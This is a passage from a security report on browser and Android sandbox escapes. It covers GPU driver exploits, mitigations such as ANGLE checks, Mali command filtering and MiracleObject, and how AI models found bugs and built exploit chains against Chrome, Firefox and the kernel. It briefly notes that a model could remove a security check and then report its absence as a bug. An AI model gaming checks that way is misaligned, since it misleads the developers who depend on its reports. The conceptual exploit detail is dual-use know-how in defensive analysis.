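Two weeks later, Red Hat's *Bug 2458791 (CVE-2026-6310)* (2026) recorded another use-after-free in Dawn. It has the same starting condition, but its description mentions a possible sandbox escape. The April entry's failure to mention one is therefore weak evidence against an escape, especially since Positive Technologies describes the April flaw as part of chains that escape the sandbox.

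These entries don't identify the victims, the other flaws in the chain or the object that Dawn released too early. In 2023, tiszka and colleagues had warned that Dawn often kept an object's bare address, assuming other code was keeping the object alive. They also warned about callbacks, pieces of code that Dawn saves to run when the graphics chip finishes a job. In one bug they found, a page could destroy a graphics device before the callback ran, and the callback would then use the device's released data. CVE-2026-5281 could be either kind of mistake, or something else.

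### How many Android kernel exploits use graphics drivers?

Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) says that most exploits against Android's kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU, but it gives no yearly breakdown. The clearest yearly figure comes from Maar, who reports that graphics drivers accounted for four out of five Android exploits in Google's annual review for 2023.

| Year | Share through graphics drivers | Known cases |
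|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No yearly figure | None described |
| 2022 | No yearly figure | One chain with flaws in the Mali driver and a sound driver |
| 2023 | 4 of 5 | The fifth exploit used the core kernel |
| 2024 | No yearly figure | A Qualcomm signal-processor driver; the Mali kernel driver |
| 2025 | No yearly figure | Adreno microcode (two flaws); Linux CPU timers |

These cases are examples, not a complete list. The 2022 chain targeted Samsung phones and needed both kernel flaws, according to Jenkins (2023). It began in Samsung's browser, with Chrome flaws that Samsung had not yet patched. In 2024, crash logs from another attack led Jenkins and his colleagues to the signal-processor driver, where they found six vulnerabilities in two and a half months. Attackers were already using at least one of them. Finding so many flaws so quickly in another kind of driver suggests that the code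 in graphics drivers isn't unusually bad. Graphics drivers stand out because every app can open them.

*The Doom of Device Drivers* explains that attackers used to need a chain of exploits to take over a privileged process before they could attack the kernel. A graphics driver lets a malicious app skip that step. Four suppliers (Arm, Qualcomm, Samsung and Imagination Technologies) provide the graphics chips for the entire Android market, so one driver flaw can work on many phones.

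Google's statement was still current in December 2025, but it is hard to tell whether graphics drivers were still in the majority in that year alone. The 2023 figure was based on only five exploits, so the share would have dropped from 80% to 40% if attackers had chosen a different target in two of them. The answer for 2025 also depends on whether flaws in the chip's microcode count as graphics driver flaws. If they do, graphics has two of the three cases in the table, and otherwise it has none. Google's figure covers only exploits that went through a driver, so it would leave out the timer flaw altogether.

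The graphics driver is still the first kernel driver to harden on Android. Google (2024) found that most exploitable GPU flaws were in the kernel part. The three graphics escapes of 2025 were all in or triggered through user-mode drivers, which is consistent with that finding because a web page has to get through the user-mode layers first, while an app can go straight to the kernel.

### Why a browser update can protect a phone with an old driver

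Chrome includes its own copy of ANGLE, so Google can change it in an ordinary Chrome update. Driver fixes take longer because the phone maker has to add the chip vendor's fix to an update for each model. Many older phones no longer get updates. Arm fixed one Mali kernel driver flaw in November 2022, but the flaw has a 2024 CVE number, and that year Arm urged users to update because of reported attacks, according to SecurityWeek.

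After Google changed ANGLE to block CVE-2025-6558, web pages could no longer trigger the Mali flaw in an updated Chrome, even on a phone whose driver still had it. A compromised renderer couldn't trigger it through WebGL either, because ANGLE makes the check in the GPU process, which the renderer doesn't control.

A browser update can also protect a phone by fixing a different flaw in the attack chain. In November 2026, Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* described a spying campaign against iPhones and Android phones and attributed it to APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* that the attackers planted code on real websites, including that of a Ukrainian gas producer, and built fake copies of others. On Android, Sharma (2026) writes in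 *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones*, they first ran code inside the browser through CVE-2026-3910, one of Chrome's two March zero-days, and also exploited a flaw in Qualcomm's Adreno driver. This suggests that CVE-2026-3910 started the chain rather than providing the escape.

Both flaws already had fixes. *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) describes the exploits as targeting N-days. The Android attack worked against Chrome 139 to 145, so a phone with a newer Chrome would have been safe from this chain even with an old driver. Tenable lists Arghire's article as a reference for CVE-2025-27038. If that was the Adreno flaw in this chain, attackers were still using it successfully long after Qualcomm fixed it.

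The attackers stole cookies, saved logins and browsing history, all of which Chrome's GPU process on Android could reach. They also took Wi-Fi passwords, which Android doesn't store with Chrome's data, so they probably escaped the app sandbox too.

Blocking calls in ANGLE has limits:

- It protects only programs that use the updated ANGLE. A malicious app can call the faulty driver directly.
- Google has to know which sequence of calls is dangerous.
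- An attacker who takes over the GPU process through another flaw can call the drivers without going through ANGLE.

It may also leave similar bugs open. tiszka and colleagues found an example in SwiftShader, a program that imitates a graphics chip using the computer's main processor. Its compiler added up the sizes of a shader's variables in a 32-bit number, which can't represent 4 GiB or more. If the variables came to 4 GiB plus 64 bytes, the total would wrap around to 64 bytes, and the compiler would set aside far too little memory.

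Google made ANGLE limit the size of variables more strictly, as it had for earlier bugs of the same type, instead of changing SwiftShader. tiszka and colleagues consider this approach risky. Shaders written for WebGPU don't go through ANGLE, so Tint would need a limit of its own. Tint was safer only by luck, because it fills variables with zeros first, and zeroing that much memory took so long that the bug was inconvenient to trigger. Google could have corrected SwiftShader itself, but with a vendor's driver, a check in ANGLE or Tint is often the only quick fix it can make.

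### Filtering commands to the Mali driver

Google and Arm have also reduced what apps can ask of the Mali kernel driver, which is in about 45% of Android devices. They reviewed its commands and sorted them by purpose:

| Type of command | Who may use it |
|---|---|
| Needed for normal drawing | Every app |
| Measuring performance and debugging apps | Android's debugging shell, and apps marked as debuggable |
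| Developing the driver itself, or no longer used by the current user-mode driver | No app in normal use |

The old commands are an easy gain because they add risk for no benefit.

Google introduced the filter in stages. It first applied the rules to a few system apps and recorded violations without blocking anything. Once Google saw from the logs that nothing would break, it made the rules the default for all apps. Developers can still get an exception, for example by marking an app as debuggable or using a rooted device.

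According to the Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering*, the QPR2 update to Android 16 gives every phone maker a template for the filter rules, but each maker has to supply the list of commands for its own driver. Arm publishes the command categories for Mali. The document names only the Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 as having the filter, so other Mali phones may not have it.

The filter also applies only to apps built for a recent enough version of Android, because older apps might need the blocked commands. An attacker may be able to avoid it by building a malicious app for an older version. An attacker who gets in through Chrome can't do this, because Chrome's developers decide which version it targets.

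The filter has to leave commands for normal drawing open, and Google hasn't published how many past exploits it would have stopped. Even if Qualcomm phones had the filter, it probably wouldn't have stopped the two Adreno microcode flaws, because those arose from commands the chip itself ran. To test the filter on a finished phone, a manufacturer should confirm that ordinary apps still draw correctly and that an untrusted app gets an error when it tries a restricted command.

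### What a GPU sandbox can and can't do

A sandbox around the GPU process limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in ANGLE, Dawn or the user-mode driver. Chrome's developers are still building one for Android. With it in place, an attacker who had exploited CVE-2025-27038 might need another flaw to reach Chrome's saved logins.

A sandbox can't cut the process off from the graphics driver, because the process needs the driver to draw. The attackers in the Adreno chain could therefore have continued to CVE-2023-33106 from inside most sandboxes. A sandbox would have had a better chance of stopping the Mali chain if its system-call filter had blocked the type of timer the attackers used. A sandbox can remove access to everything except the driver, and command filtering can then narrow what the process can do with the driver.

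### Fuzzing drivers and shader compilers

Graphics code is hard to fuzz well. tiszka and colleagues list three obstacles to fuzzing Chrome's command buffer:

- The fuzzer has to run Chrome with several processes at once.
- It has to remember what earlier commands created, because later commands refer to it.
- Some features run only on a computer with a real graphics chip.

In 2023 they thought manual review was the best way to find bugs there, but that snapshot fuzzing, which Mozilla uses on Firefox's messages, might help.

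Dawn was easier to fuzz. Its fuzzers fed it the kind of byte streams a compromised renderer could send, and tested both its checks and the code behind them. But Google's fuzzing service could test only Dawn's Vulkan code, because most of it runs without a graphics chip. The Metal and Direct3D code got no such testing. CVE-2025-14174, which was in the Metal code of a separate library, ANGLE, shows that platform-specific bugs matter.

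Shader compilers are hard to fuzz because random text almost never forms a valid shader. Google's fuzzers therefore mainly tested the code in Tint that reads shaders and rejects bad ones, and didn't reach the compilers in SwiftShader or the vendors' drivers. tiszka and colleagues recommended generating valid but unusual shaders, as Google already does with JavaScript programs to test V8. Such shaders would pass Tint's checks and test the compiler optimizations underneath. Fuzzing would still miss some bugs, so they also recommended regular manual reviews.

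For closed-source drivers, they saw more fuzzing as the only approach Google could apply on a large scale. Google can run a driver and check for crashes without having the source code, but it needs the right hardware. Crashes are also harder to explain without the source code, so the vendor usually has to find the cause and write the fix.

### MiracleObject and bounds checking

Google can do more about the code it compiles itself. *MiracleObject*, by the Chromium developer haraken (2023), reported that MiraclePtr covered 55% of use-after-frees in the processes that supported it. Of the remainder, 42% (about 19% of the total) involved pointers on the stack, the memory that holds a function's temporary variables, and 25% (about 11% of the total) were in third-party code. Counting references from every temporary variable would slow Chrome down too much.

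MiracleObject avoids the counting by protecting chosen types of object. The draft design works as follows:

1. When a thread releases a protected object, Chrome overwrites the object with a fixed pattern and puts its memory in quarantine.
2. When the thread finishes its current task, its stack is empty, so none of its temporary variables can still point to the object. Chrome then makes the memory available again.
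3. If the quarantine grows past a limit, such as 10 MB, before the task ends, Chrome searches the stack for addresses of quarantined objects. It keeps those objects and releases the others.

An attacker could fill the quarantine to force the search, which can miss a pointer. The design also doesn't help when the program stores a pointer outside the stack and uses it in a later task. haraken therefore aimed only to make bugs harder to exploit, not to protect against them well enough for Chrome's security team to lower their severity.

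In July 2026, Google said it was deploying MiracleObject and aimed to neutralize up to 90% of use-after-frees on the GPU process's main thread, accepting slower code there in return. The deployed version may differ from the 2023 draft.

Google is also extending MiraclePtr to Skia, ANGLE and Dawn, and to pointers kept in C++ containers such as lists and sets. Both extensions apply to the buffer bug that tiszka and colleagues found, in which Dawn stored a buffer's address in a set and used it after the page had discarded the buffer. MiracleObject's quarantine could have ended by then, but a MiraclePtr in the set would have kept the memory from being reused.

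The other project extends the bounds checks in Chrome's own code to the same three libraries. Google is also working on overflow checks for calculations of how much memory to allocate, and on keeping objects that contain pointers in a different part of memory from those that don't. This separation would make it harder for an attacker exploiting a use-after-free to put chosen data where the program will read a pointer.

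Neither MiracleObject nor these checks protect code inside a vendor's driver. The freed memory in CVE-2025-27038 belonged to Qualcomm's library, which Google can't recompile. In CVE-2025-14174, a type that kept the buffer's address and length together might have stopped ANGLE from passing the wrong size to Apple's driver. But once the driver had the wrong size, no bounds check in ANGLE could have prevented the out-of-bounds access.

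## What AI bug finding has turned up in sandbox boundaries

Years of fuzzing and manual review missed many flaws in the code that enforces sandboxes, and in 2026 AI models began finding them in large numbers. Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The same models can also help attackers. By October, two companies had used AI to build attacks that started from a web page and escaped Chrome's sandbox.

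### From reading code to running a test

For a few years, Mozilla tried using models such as GPT-4 to review risky code, but too many of their bug reports were false. Results improved once developers put newer models in a harness (software that gives a model instructions and tools), which let the models run the program and test whether suspected bugs were real.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple harness that they used at the AI company Anthropic:

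1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Code that parses data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Separate copies of the model each take one file, starting with the highest rated. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about a flaw.
4. It runs the program to check the hypothesis, adds debugging code if necessary, and tries again if it was wrong.
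5. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a test that triggers it.
6. A fresh copy of the model gets the report and judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

The instructions in step 3 are little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Mozilla similarly tells the model that a certain part of the code has a bug and asks it to build a test.

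Requiring a test spares developers from checking reports that only sound plausible. It works best for memory errors, because AddressSanitizer shows whether one occurred. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

Logic errors are harder to confirm, because confirming one depends on which requests a privileged process should refuse. Google encourages Chrome's developers to write this down in SECURITY.md files, which a second "critic" model uses to assess the findings. The Chrome team also gives its models the browser's past CVEs and full change history. It runs the models over the same code several times, because a model can miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next.

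The searches are cheap compared with an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### Mozilla's rule for escapes

When Mozilla searches for sandbox escapes, it lets the model change Firefox's source code to imitate a compromised content process. The altered code may run only in the sandboxed process, as in Chromium's guide for AI tools. Otherwise, the model could remove a security check from the parent process and report its absence as a bug. Mozilla's bug bounty program has similar rules for human researchers.

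In its first experiments with its own harness, Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to search for sandbox escapes. Developers watched the model work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many copies in parallel, each on one file. They also had to connect the harness to the systems that remove duplicate reports, track bugs and ship fixes. After that, switching to a better model was trivial. Mozilla moved to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, and found it better at finding bugs, building tests and explaining what was wrong.

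The 423 security fixes that Mozilla released in April 2026 came from these sources:

| How the bug was found | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla says the three middle rows total 111 bugs, split roughly evenly. Its AI system therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or a little over 80%. Outside researchers alone reported more bugs than the total for a normal month in 2025, and some of those researchers probably used AI too.

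Of the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla usually assigns a high rating based on the type of crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has built an attack. It hasn't published how many of the 271 were sandbox escapes. Four of the 12 bugs it described publicly start from a compromised content process, but Mozilla calls that selection "somewhat arbitrary", so the proportion may be very different in the full set.

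### Two Firefox escapes

One of the four was a race in IndexedDB, a feature that lets websites store data on the user's computer. The parent process keeps a reference count for some IndexedDB objects, which is the number of parts of the program using each one, and releases an object when its count reaches zero. A compromised content process could time its messages to make the count wrong.

For example, suppose two parts of the program are using an object, so its count is 2. Two threads then race to update the count, one to add a user and the other to remove one, and both read 2. The first thread writes 3, and then the second writes 1. The object still has two users, but the count is now 1. When either user finishes, the count drops to zero and the parent releases an object that the other is still using.

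The result is a use-after-free in the parent process and potentially a sandbox escape. Races are often hard to trigger because the timing has to be exact, but the model built a test that worked reliably. For another published bug, a race in the networking feature WebTransport, the model sent thousands of certificate hashes so that the parent took longer to copy them, which made the timing easier.

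The other example involves how Firefox stores JavaScript values. The JavaScript engine stores each value, whether a number or a pointer to an object, in 64 bits. It can do this because the standard format for decimal numbers has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. About nine quadrillion bit patterns mean NaN. The engine needs only one of them, so it uses others to hold pointers, with a tag that marks each as a pointer.

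This is safe as long as every real NaN has the standard pattern. In the flaw Mozilla describes, the parent process could receive a number from another process with its bits unchanged. A compromised content process could therefore send a NaN whose bits the parent's JavaScript engine would read as a pointer to an object. The attacker could choose the address and so make the parent treat false data as a real object. The usual protection is to replace any incoming NaN with the standard one.

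Chrome's pseudo-handle flaw had a similar cause. The number −2 and the strange NaN are both valid values of the expected type, but they mean something else in the receiving process. Developers reviewing message code can look for this kind of flaw by checking whether the receiver gives a special meaning to any bit pattern that each value can take.

### A 13-year-old escape in Chrome

In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found bugs in V8 and Chrome's graphics stack. In early 2026, the Chrome team built a harness that used Gemini models to search much more of the browser.

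One of the bugs it found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. A compromised renderer with no access to local files could trick the browser process into using its own access to read them, making the browser process a confused deputy. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545 and attributes it to insufficient data validation in Navigation, the code that takes a tab from one page to another.

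Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek put the total for 2026 at more than 1,800 by late July. These totals cover all of Chrome, and Google hasn't said how many were sandbox escapes.

As more bugs were found, people became the bottleneck. By March 2026, Google had already received more outside bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Checking a report had typically taken a person 5 to 30 minutes, and Google now automates much of that work. For most vulnerabilities, AI models also propose several fixes, a critic model compares them, and other models write tests before a developer reviews the result.

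More than 100 people contributed code to the effort at Mozilla, but smaller teams have less help. According to a Linux developer cited by InfoQ (2026), the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, at least an elevenfold increase, and most of the reports were correct. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini was also holding back several hundred kernel crashes because he hadn't had time to check them.

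### How quickly models learned to build attacks

In March 2026, AI still found flaws much more easily than it exploited them. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic then asked the model to exploit them. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a JavaScript shell, which runs Firefox's JavaScript engine outside the browser, so neither had to escape a sandbox.

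A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times in the same test. It had also written a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. They gave no technical details because the flaws were still unpatched.

It isn't clear how much of this chain the model built alone. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found and combined the initial flaws in several browsers without help, and that they then "worked with" the model to make the exploits more severe. In one case, this produced a web page that let an attacker write directly to the kernel. They don't say whether this exploit was the four-flaw chain.

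*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results from two new tests. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model receives a known V8 flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to write an exploit. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so for any of the flaws with the same harness. The exploits had to get past the "V8 sandbox", a barrier inside the renderer that separates a page's JavaScript objects from the rest of the process's memory. An attacker who gets past it controls the renderer but still has to escape the separate sandbox around the process.

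The other test, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended within a two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. However, the testers turned off security protections such as kernel address randomization, so the results overstate what the models could have done against a normal system in that time.

### Three AI-assisted chains through Chrome

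Since then, three teams have described AI-assisted attacks on Chrome. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security company Calif, describes one. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes another, by XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes the third.

| Team | Flaws | How far the attack got | Time taken |
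|---|---|---|---|
| Calif, June | 5 | Chrome's GPU process | 3 months, part-time |
| XBOW, August | 3 | Outside the renderer's sandbox on Windows | 6 days |
| Anthropic, October | 4 | Outside the browser's sandbox on a Mac | Not given |

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain before these models existed. XBOW's own first submission to Google took two months. For the six-day chain, the company split the work among agents that searched in parallel, each with a narrow goal. Google paid $250,000 for the chain, the first full-chain reward under rules introduced in April. The estimate for a human team comes from XBOW, which benefits from the comparison, but the reward confirms that the attack worked.

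XBOW's chain used a bug in V8's compiler, one in the decoder for animated WebP images and one in Crashpad, Chrome's crash-reporting system. The Crashpad bug probably provided the sandbox escape, since renderers run JavaScript and decode images inside the sandbox. Defenders therefore need to include support services such as crash reporting when they list what a renderer can reach.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes Anthropic's Chrome exploit chain. The first two flaws gave the attacker control of the renderer. A race condition in CacheStorage, which stores web data for later use, then revealed the browser process's memory layout. Finally, a use-after-free in FedCM, a sign-in feature, let the attacker run code outside the sandbox. MiraclePtr, Chrome's defense against use-after-free exploits, either didn't cover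 the FedCM pointer or failed to stop the exploit. Google fixed the last of the flaws in Chrome 156.

Anthropic described four other attacks found by the same unreleased model, on Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, but only the Chrome attack ran code outside a browser's sandbox. Anthropic also reported 62 critical or high-severity Chrome flaws that Google had fixed by version 156, including 13 sandbox escapes. It says the attacks required "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step.

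Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack impossible without another flaw from those that only make it tedious. The first kind is more likely to last, because a model can do tedious work quickly. The researchers who attacked the Pixel 9 estimated that a system-call filter, which was missing, would have delayed them by at least a month. If the filter only made them look for another way to do the same thing, AI might reduce that month to days. Removing the decoder's access to the video driver, however, would have forced them to find a flaw somewhere else.

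### Real attacks

Attackers have started to use AI to exploit software. In May, Google announced the first known zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed and criminal groups were using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions.

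No attacker has been publicly confirmed to have used AI to find or build an escape from a browser or phone sandbox. Such cases could go unnoticed, though, because investigators usually can't tell from an exploit how its author found the flaw. They may learn that from an attacker's leaked files or an AI company's records, but they rarely have either. The exploit chains built by researchers also show that such attacks are now possible. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that XBOW used a model that was already available to the public.

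### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, although attackers might do better at first. They compare AI models with fuzzers, which some people feared would help attackers but which are now a standard tool for defenders. The comparison is useful, but a fuzzer only finds a crash, while a model can also write the exploit. Anthropic engineers with no security training have asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

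The best argument for defenders is that the stock of old flaws is finite. Nobody is adding bugs to the Firefox code of 15 years ago, so each fix leaves fewer for an attacker to find. But the stock is clearly not exhausted. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it hadn't found all the bugs. Chrome's large batches of fixes continued into the autumn. Chrome 155 patched 247 vulnerabilities in early October (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities*), and Chrome 156 followed two weeks later with 353 fixes. Those 353 included 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-frees (Arghire, 2026, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*).

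In July, Chrome 151 fixed seven critical bugs, all found by Google. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists six critical bugs for Chrome 156, five of them reported by outsiders. Four of those reports came from Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic researcher, and one came from OpenAI's Codex Security. All five arrived between 5 and 15 October, after Google had been searching the code with AI for months. A different model or researcher can evidently still find serious bugs that Google's search missed, and an attacker could do the same.

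The number of flaws left in a sandbox boundary matters more than the number fixed. Suppose an attacker needs only one flaw and has the same chance, *p*, of finding each, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flaws left.

| Flaws left | Attacker finds each with 5% chance | Attacker finds each with 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
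| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |

If defenders fix 80 of 100 flaws while AI raises the attacker's chance of success per flaw from 5% to 30%, the attacker is no worse off. Fixing flaws makes little difference at that boundary until only a few remain.

Several boundaries in a row make an attack much harder. The stronger attacker gets through three boundaries about 58% of the time when each has five flaws left, but less than 3% of the time when each has one. A single flaw is enough only when there is no other barrier, as in the Samsung image parser.

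The calculation assumes that defenders' and attackers' discoveries are unrelated. But people using similar models will often find the same bugs, which favours whoever searches first. Restricting Mythos Preview to selected organizations was an attempt to give defenders that head start. APNIC (2026) published a researcher's argument that such restrictions matter less than they seem to, because a good harness with ordinary commercial models can reproduce many of the same discoveries. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could also turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

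Every release can add flaws, which weakens the argument that the stock of them is finite. Google accepts that scanning the whole codebase can't keep up with changes to Chrome, so it also uses models to check each change. In May alone, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. The models can also look for changes that make old code elsewhere unsafe, a common cause of use-after-frees. Attackers can't match this advantage, because they can't search code before its developers have written it. But a company has to choose to run these checks. The Pixel 10's video driver was new code, and two researchers found a flaw in it in two hours.

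Access to source code also helps defenders, though less than it used to. Chromium, Firefox and Linux are open source, so attackers can read the code too. With closed-source software such as the vendors' user-mode graphics drivers, the owner can build it with AddressSanitizer, read the comments and test changes, while an outsider has only the compiled program. AI narrows that gap because a model can reconstruct approximate source code and check its findings against the compiled program. Carlini and colleagues found flaws this way in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware.

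Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code. The model built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, the most powerful Windows account. The patches had shown it where to look, and the exploits started from an ordinary user's program, which can reach more of the kernel than a renderer can, so they weren't browser escapes. Still, they show that a driver vendor can't rely on keeping its source code secret. The vendor is in the best position to search its own driver for bugs with AI. If it doesn't, Google can only test the driver from outside or block dangerous commands in ANGLE.

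Design changes may give defenders their most durable advantage. Firefox's frozen prototypes, which blocked many escape attempts by Mozilla's AI models, should also stop an attacker's model unless that model finds a flaw in the protection or a way around it. Any defender with a similar harness can see which barriers are working from the logs of failed attempts.

AI bug finding probably helps defenders more than attackers in browsers, where the owner can search the code, change its design and ship fixes itself. Attackers have better prospects in phone drivers and other vendor code, because the company that finds a flaw there often can't fix it, and the company that could fix it may not be looking for flaws.

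### What the zero-day record can show

There is too little data for 2026 to tell whether attackers have fewer zero-days, as one might expect if AI were already helping defenders. Of the eight exploited Chrome zero-days that Google had patched by 10 November, only one is known to have been a sandbox escape. Google Threat Intelligence Group hasn't yet published its full-year count.

The eight do show that attackers still had working flaws after mass fixing. Three of them came to light in September and November, after Google had fixed the 1,072 bugs in Chrome 149 and 150. The total number of fixes is also a poor guide to attacks, since Google had fixed more than 1,800 bugs by late July alone, more than 200 for each of the eight.

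The record can't show how many zero-days attackers would have had without the AI searches. A rise or fall next year would also be hard to interpret, because the count depends partly on how many attacks investigators catch. Some exploits used in 2026 may be older than the models.

The age of the exploited code would be better evidence. If defenders are fixing most of the old flaws, attackers should increasingly depend on bugs introduced in the past year or two. The searches are missing the flaws that matter to attackers if ten-year-old bugs keep being exploited. Google's automated system already adds to each bug report when the flaw entered Chrome. Publishing that date for every exploited flaw would let outsiders check which is happening, without revealing how any attack worked.

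## Getting fixes to users before attackers use them

A fix protects only the people who have installed it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in public source code and users running it. AI makes this gap more dangerous because a model can turn a published fix into a working attack with much less expert effort.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

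A patch, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug", changes the faulty code and often adds the missing check. When Qualcomm made its Adreno driver reject jobs with more than 32 sync points, anyone who compared the old and new code could see that the old driver had accepted more. Defenders can learn from fixes too, as Mozilla's developers did from Chrome's pseudo-handle fix.

For many flaws, the fix is public before any report or advisory. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of generating test attacks from fixes, also found that over 70% of fixes for flaws with CVE numbers include no test files. Without these files, attackers have no ready-made trigger and users can't easily check that the fix works. The study's best method still produced working demonstrations for 58% of 190 known flaws in JavaScript software from the fixes alone, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. But flaws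 in browsers and kernels are usually much harder to exploit.

Chrome's developers keep bug reports private until most users have updated, but the code changes are public. The security company Hacktron suggests that Chrome could keep fixes to V8 out of the public code until the release that contains them is out. Attackers then couldn't study a fix before users could install it. This wouldn't protect people who haven't restarted their browsers after the release, because an attacker can compare the old and new compiled programs. Mythos Preview has already built exploits from Windows patches this way, without the source code, and *CyberBinGym* (2026) is a benchmark for this task.

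### What AI has built from published fixes

In Anthropic's test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable. The researchers then asked it to use each one to gain higher privileges, combining it with other flaws if necessary. More than half of the 40 attempts succeeded, with no human help after the initial prompt.

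One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while skilled researchers have typically needed days to weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. That example was chosen to show what the model could do, so it may not be typical. The model might also have seen discussions of these flaws in its training data, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

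Like the Windows exploits, these didn't start inside a sandbox. The exploits in *Aftershock* (2026) are closer to sandbox escapes because they had to work from an ordinary Android app. For each flaw, the paper's AI agents started with only the public fix. They had to determine whether the flaw affected a particular Android kernel, work out how to trigger it and build an exploit. They produced 17 verified exploits from 152 candidate flaws.

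The fixes for those 17 flaws took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, and only three of the flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins. A phone maker that applied only the fixes named in the bulletins would have missed the other 14.

### Old browser engines inside other apps

Discord, Slack and many other desktop apps use Electron, a framework that packages a web app with its own copy of Chromium. Updating Chrome doesn't update these copies. Hacktron listed the Chromium versions on one researcher's computer in spring 2026, when Chrome 147 was current. The last column is an estimate based on one new version every four weeks, the normal schedule at the time.

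| App | Chrome version inside | Versions behind | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 132 | 15 | 60 weeks |
| Discord | 138 | 9 | 36 weeks |
| Cursor | 142 | 5 | 20 weeks |
| Notion | 144 | 3 | 12 weeks |
| Claude Desktop | 146 | 1 | 4 weeks |

The researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build an attack on the engine in Discord, using flaws that Chrome's developers had already fixed. It succeeded after a week, with $2,283 in API fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The researcher didn't teach the model how to write exploits, but stopped it when it was repeating itself and eventually told it which flaw to use. Before that, 27 approaches had failed. Neither the researcher nor the model could exploit CVE-2026-3910, one of Chrome's March zero-days.

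The attack needed only two flaws because Discord's main window had no sandbox. In the other four apps, where the sandbox was on, an attacker would have needed a third flaw. The researcher thought that was possible but had run out of patience, so the experiment doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could escape Chrome's sandbox. The target was also a test build of Chrome 138, according to the technical write-up. To attack real Discord users, an attacker would still have needed a way to run a script on Discord's own pages.

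Administrators can reduce this risk by listing the apps that contain a browser engine and checking each engine's version and sandbox. If an app's engine is far out of date, people may be able to use the same service in an up-to-date browser. The app's developer is responsible for turning the sandbox on for every window, which would help even when the engine is old.

### Are real attacks coming sooner?

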